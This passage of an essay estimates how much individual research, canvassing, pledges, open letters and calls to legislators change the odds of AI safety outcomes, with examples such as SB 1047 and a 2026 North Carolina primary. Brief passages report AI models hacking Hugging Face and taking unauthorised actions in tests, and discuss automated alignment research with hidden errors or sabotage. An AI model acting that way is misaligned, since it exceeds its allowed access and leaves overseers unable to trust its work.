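- **Additive.** AI systems do the equivalent of 180,000 researcher-years alongside the humans' 20,000. The chance of success rises from 33% to 58%, but a human researcher-year now adds only 1 in 1.8 million, a tenth of its former value.
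- **Multiplicative.** AI makes every human researcher-year ten times as productive. The chance of success again rises to 58%. Each unit of work is worth a tenth as much as before, but a human now contributes ten units, so a researcher-year still adds 1 in 184,000.

The comparison of starting ideas suggests that, for failures with good benchmarks, a human's research ideas are closer to the additive case. Humans still chose the failures and the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues propose that humans build the tests, AI systems search for methods and humans refine the most promising ones. A person who builds a good test may contribute to everything the agents do with it.

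Human work may become more valuable where progress is hard to measure. Suppose again that alignment has two necessary parts, and that AI raises the chance of solving the measurable part from 33% to 90%. A human researcher-year on the other part then raises the chance of solving alignment by 1 in 205,000 instead of 1 in 566,000, because the measurable part is more likely to be solved too.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why automation may work less well on the harder part. Many alignment tasks have no clear test of success, so automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither humans nor AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe the next system was safe, even if no AI had sabotaged the research. In the model's terms, they would think *R* had passed *D* when it had not.

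Under those conditions, checking could be worth more than further research. Suppose, again only for illustration, that automated researchers deliver an apparent solution with a 20% chance of a fatal hidden error, and that 1,000 researcher-years of human checking would halve that chance. On average, each researcher-year of checking would then add 1 in 10,000 to the chance of success, about 18 times the figure in the original example. But this assumes that humans can find the errors, which the paper questions.

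## Political support for AI safety as a threshold outcome

Delaying dangerous AI systems would give every alignment researcher more time. In the earlier illustration with 20,000 researcher-years, if about 6,000 people worked in the field by the end, an extra year would raise the chance of success by about 2.8 percentage points, far more than one researcher could add. But a government would have to impose the delay, or several companies would have to agree to it, and neither is likely without enough political support.

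What counts as enough depends on the kind of threshold:

- A *formal* threshold is set by law or procedure, such as a majority in a parliament or the number of countries that must ratify a treaty.
- A *declared* threshold is one that organisers announce in advance, such as the number of pledges they need before they hold a march.
- An *informal* threshold is the level of support at which officials or companies change course. Nobody announces it, and the officials may not know it themselves.

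### Votes, vetoes and ratifications

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. In August 2024 the state Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill had seven more votes than the 41 it needed to pass the Assembly, so one more vote there would not have changed the outcome.

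A second formal threshold was the two-thirds vote in each house needed to override a veto, which means 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. But California's legislature has not overridden a veto for more than forty years, and some of the bill's supporters might have refused to defy the governor, so in practice the bill depended on his decision.

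In 2025 the US Congress voted twice on a plan to stop states from enforcing many of their own AI laws. The plan was part of a large budget bill that the House passed in May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the AI clause and would have voted no because of it. Her no vote would have defeated the bill that day, although party leaders would probably have revised it and tried again.

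On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. It would have been removed even if 48 of those 99 senators had switched sides, so winning over the 99th made no difference. But the final count doesn't show how close the decision had been a few days earlier. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, had agreed to a weaker five-year version with Ted Cruz, the clause's main defender, and she abandoned the deal the day before the vote. Once the clause was sure to lose, its supporters had little reason to go on record for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Anyone who helped change Blackburn's mind may therefore have made a large difference.

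A treaty can set several conditions for taking effect. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. If two members and three non-members had ratified it, ratification by another non-member would not bring it into force, but ratification by a third member would.

### A volunteer in a close race

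Groups with an interest in AI policy now spend heavily on congressional elections. One of the closest of these races was the March 2026 Democratic primary in North Carolina's Fourth District. According to WHQR's *NC Congresswoman Valerie Foushee holds off primary challenger Nida Allam* (2026), Foushee led 49.18% to 48.22%, a margin of 1,202 votes, with all precincts reporting. Allam conceded the next day without asking for a recount, according to WUNC's *Allam concedes to Foushee in Congressional primary, won't seek recount* (2026).

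Those figures imply about 125,000 votes. No one person's vote decided the result, since reversing it would have required 602 of Foushee's voters to switch to Allam. But a volunteer deciding whether to help did not know what the margin would be. The table estimates the chance that 40 hours of her canvassing would make a difference to AI policy. Every input except the number of votes is an assumption.

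| Step | Assumption | Chance so far |
|---|---|---|
| One extra vote changes the winner | 125,000 votes; she expects a tie, with a standard deviation of 10 points in the margin | 1 in 31,000 |
| She adds six votes | Six conversations an hour, and one extra vote for every 40 conversations | 1 in 5,200 |
| The two candidates would act differently on a major AI law | 10% | 1 in 52,000 |
| One member's actions decide whether that law passes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 52 million |

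The calculation also assumes that she doesn't replace another volunteer or provoke the other side's supporters into voting. The forecast has only a modest effect on the result. Foushee beat Allam by nine points in 2022, and if the volunteer had expected the same gap again, the first figure would have been 1 in 47,000 instead of 1 in 31,000. The last two steps are much less certain and account for most of the reduction.

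The volunteer might also be wrong about which candidate is better on AI. Foushee sits on a House commission on AI and listed regulating AI among her priorities, while Allam wanted a national moratorium on AI data centres. A volunteer worried about AI could reasonably have been only 60% sure of her choice. The earlier 2*q* − 1 correction then reduces the expected value of her work to a fifth, equivalent to a 1-in-260-million chance of passing a good law. If that law would delay dangerous systems by a year, and the delay would cut the risk to eight billion people by 2.8 percentage points, her 40 hours save about 0.9 of a life in expectation. That is a lot for a week's work, but changing the 1-in-1,000 assumption to 1 in 100,000 would reduce it to less than a hundredth of a life.

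The groups that paid for advertising had a better chance of deciding the race. Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political committee aligned with Anthropic, spent $1.6 million supporting Foushee, according to TAG24's *Nida Allam sends warning to Democratic Party*. That money decided the race if it moved the margin by at least one vote for every $1,330, but nobody has shown whether it did. Total outside spending was just under $4.5 million, with 53% of it favouring Foushee, according to Carolina Journal's *Foushee narrowly wins NC-4 Democratic primary as challenger Allam concedes*.

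### The march that needs 100,000 pledges

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its website asks readers to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. According to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, because a small march can send the wrong message. By 31 May 2026, they had 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target.

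*Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, a post by the page's designer from about February 2026, gave the count as 711. Pledges so grew by roughly 90 a month over the spring, and at that rate the march would take about 90 years to reach its target. The designer hoped that passing 1,000 would help, because people might then take the march seriously. That would make 1,000 an informal threshold below the declared one, similar to the personal thresholds in Granovetter's crowd. The count did pass 1,000, but the May figure shows no sign of a cascade.

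The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supports the march, tells readers that "you can be sure your presence will count" because the march will go ahead only if enough people pledge. MIRI is right that this condition keeps people from travelling to Washington for a tiny march, but it doesn't make each person's pledge pivotal. If 130,000 people pledge, the march will go ahead even without any one of them.

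A pledge can still be worth making because its expected cost is so low. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the final count is between 50,000 and 150,000, with every number in that range equally likely, and practically no chance that it is higher. One more pledge then has a 1-in-100-million chance of triggering the march. If travelling costs each marcher $600, the pledge has an expected cost of about 30 cents to the person making it and 60 cents to the other marchers. It is worth making if the march would do more than $90 million worth of good. Someone who thinks a treaty could prevent human extinction may well believe it would, though a march might not make a treaty more likely.

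Commenters on the designer's post disagreed about small marches. One pointed out that Greta Thunberg's school strike for the climate started with a single 15-year-old. Another suggested a march of 10,000 first, since a successful rally can attract more people to the next one. The designer replied that organising 10,000 people might take nearly as much work as organising 100,000, and would use up favours that the organisers could ask of famous supporters only once. For comparison, Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that more than 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 and hundreds joined another later in the year.

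Protesters in San Francisco have asked the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing development if every other major company credibly does the same, as Sloan (2026) describes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*. This would be a declared threshold that requires unanimity. If there are six companies and each of the other five has an independent 80% chance of committing, the sixth has a 33% chance of being pivotal. If each has only a 50% chance, the figure is 3%. Because a single refusal releases everyone, a company risks little by making the promise, but the promise is also hard to bring into effect.

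### Letters from AI company staff

Informal thresholds are harder to study because people can see what followed a campaign but not what would have happened without it. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later, employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. By 22 November OpenAI had announced his return under a mostly new board.

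The letter very probably contributed, since the staff could have carried out their threat and the board gave them most of what they demanded. But Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and talks about it had started before the letter appeared. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman, changed his mind and signed the letter. Nobody can say which of these pressures would have been enough without the others, or whether 400 signatures would have worked as well as 700. The outcome also wasn't clearly a victory for safety, since an employee who thought the board was protecting OpenAI's safety mission would regard Altman's return as a loss.

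The statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatories on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,386. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warn that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are asking for preparation for a possible slowdown, not for one to start now. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

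Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had discussed the need to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training. Fortune (2026) attributes these steps partly to the growing concern expressed in the letter, but adds that the companies were investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. Both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

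The incidents could also explain the pauses. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that, the week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A company that discovers this has reason to stop and investigate even if none of its staff sign a letter. The disclosure may also have persuaded people to sign. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of the letter's effect. Its signatories also wanted government support for an international effort, not pauses, and members of Congress were still demanding that the government act later in 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

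The letter most clearly affected what people knew about one another's views. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. An employee who privately favoured a slowdown could now see that more than a thousand colleagues and rivals thought one might be needed. That knowledge could affect later decisions, even if the letter changed none in July.

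A large number of supporters doesn't guarantee a response. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published a letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed it.

### What one more signature or call adds

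Someone deciding whether to sign in July 2026 could not know how many signatures would move the US government, if any number would. Suppose she thought there was a 5% chance that officials would respond once signatures reached some threshold between 100 and 5,000, and that the threshold was equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. After the first 1,134 signatures, one more would have about a 1-in-89,000 chance of reaching the threshold. That chance is small, but signing takes a minute and could lead the government of the most important country for AI development to respond.

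If 1,386 signatures turn out not to have been enough, the next one has about a 1-in-105,000 chance of reaching the threshold. Failure so far barely changes this chance, because it narrows the range in which the threshold could lie but also makes it less likely that officials will respond to any number of signatures.

The calculation treats all signatures alike, which is unrealistic. Officials may pay more attention to the head of Anthropic than to a hundred engineers, and the threshold may depend on which companies are represented. If officials were waiting for senior figures, an ordinary employee's signature might make no direct difference, however many people had signed, though a long list may make it easier for a senior figure to join.

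A politician can also have an informal threshold for acting. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its activists at a conference but told them she could not act without public support. This is a single anecdote from a group with an interest in telling it, but the situation it describes is common. In such cases, a constituent's call may matter because the politician already agrees and wants political cover.

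A call to a legislator then changes the outcome only if further thresholds are met. In August 2024, a Californian might have expected 48 Assembly members to vote for SB 1047, with a standard deviation of four. On that estimate, one more yes vote had about a 1-in-74 chance of being the decisive 41st. If her call had a 1-in-500 chance of changing her own member's vote, and the governor had a 40% chance of signing, the call had about a 1-in-93,000 chance of making SB 1047 law. A call to the governor's office would have been better if it had more than about a 1-in-90,000 chance of changing his decision. Campaigners usually find it easier to reach their local member, but calling the governor's office may be more useful when a bill has a comfortable majority and the governor is undecided.

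If a campaigner had been certain of the veto, the first call would have had almost no value, however close the Assembly vote. Likewise, anyone who knew on the morning of 1 July 2025 that nearly every senator would vote to remove the AI clause had no reason to phone another one about it. These cases are the political equivalents of the safe state, and campaigners can often recognise them in advance.

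### When the law is weaker than hoped

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, in September 2025. It mainly requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also focuses on transparency, became law that December.

A later compromise reduces the value at stake in the original decision. Suppose SB 1047 would have been worth 100 units and SB 53 is worth 30. If the defeat of SB 1047 was sure to lead to SB 53, then passing SB 1047 was worth only 70 units more than its defeat. Using the full 100 would overestimate the value of being pivotal by more than 40%.

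Votes that SB 1047 didn't need to pass may still have helped SB 53. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on AI policy, and SB 53 drew on their report. The large majority for SB 1047 may have made him more willing to accept a compromise the following year. If so, a 49th Assembly vote could have had a small effect on the content or timing of that compromise. This is plausible, but the effect can't be measured from one state's history.

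Weak laws can also do harm if they prevent stronger ones. A federal law with modest requirements might cancel stricter state laws, so a campaigner who helps pass it could leave the country less protected than before. The sponsors of three state laws already passed aren't satisfied with them. They write in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, that protecting the public from powerful AI has become even more urgent.

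### When a campaign provokes opposition

Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York in 2026. The political committee Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $8 million to defeat him. Groups favouring AI safety then spent more than $19 million supporting him. With most votes counted, he had lost the June Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

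Nobody knows how Bores would have done if neither AI group had spent money on the race. His odds on the prediction market Kalshi were 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% on the eve of the election. The attacks brought him publicity and donations, so they may have helped him. But he was also running against a candidate who had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg.

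The larger effect may be on other politicians. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Bores warned the spending would deter lawmakers from regulating AI. If sponsoring a bill attracts millions of dollars in attack ads, a legislator who supports regulation may keep quiet. The expected difference of Bores's campaign therefore depends partly on whether it encouraged more lawmakers than it frightened off.

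Support from AI safety groups can also cause a backlash. After losing in North Carolina, Allam said the AI lobby had bought its first seat in Congress, referring to the committee tied to Anthropic. Voters who dislike AI companies may not care which of them favour regulation. In New York, Lasher promised in his victory speech not to take instructions from AI companies on either side.

The 2023 pause letter may be another example. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* argues that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who proposes restrictions, and that the letter weakened a later, better statement about extinction risk. If that is right, the letter's 1,000th signature did slight harm. The claim is hard to test because, without the letter, opponents of regulation would presumably have found something else to mock.

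### If slowing down would do harm

This section has mostly assumed that regulation or a slowdown would help. Many people think it would do harm, which would make the expected difference from supporting it negative. Different objections apply to different proposals, so someone can oppose one law and support another.

Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to set a national framework that helps the United States win its race with China and create jobs. In its view, separate state laws burden American companies without making anyone safer. Supporters of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, make a different case. In a summer 2026 letter that Willison quotes, they say the tradition of building on existing technologies has driven innovation since the rise of open-source software. Restrictions designed for a few large companies could make such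 work difficult or illegal.

Newsom objected to SB 1047 on safety grounds, writing in his veto message that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company, signed *Pacing the Frontier* but added that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse" (Financial Express, *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*).

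A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean six million more deaths. In the illustration at the start of this section, the same delay saves about 230 million lives in expectation, so it is still well worthwhile. But this result depends on the assumption that the delay lowers the risk of extinction by 2.8 percentage points. Someone who thinks an extra year would lower it by less than 0.075 points should oppose the delay, even if nothing else goes wrong.

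The argument about international competition doesn't depend on such optimism. Suppose that if the United States slowed down alone, there would be a 30% chance that a less careful developer elsewhere took the lead, and that its lead would raise the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The expected increase of three points would outweigh the gain from more research. Someone who opposed a unilateral slowdown for this reason might still support an international agreement that stopped everyone at once, which the July letter asked the government to prepare for.

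An opponent is as likely to be pivotal as a supporter. If one volunteer wins six votes for a candidate and another wins six for the rival, their efforts cancel, and at least one of them has worked for the wrong side. The volunteer in North Carolina was 60% sure of her choice, so 2*q* − 1 was 0.2. Suppose a few days of reading were equally likely to leave her 80% sure that she was right or 60% sure that she was wrong. If she then worked for whichever side she favoured, 2*q* − 1 would average 0.4, and each hour of canvassing would do twice as much good.
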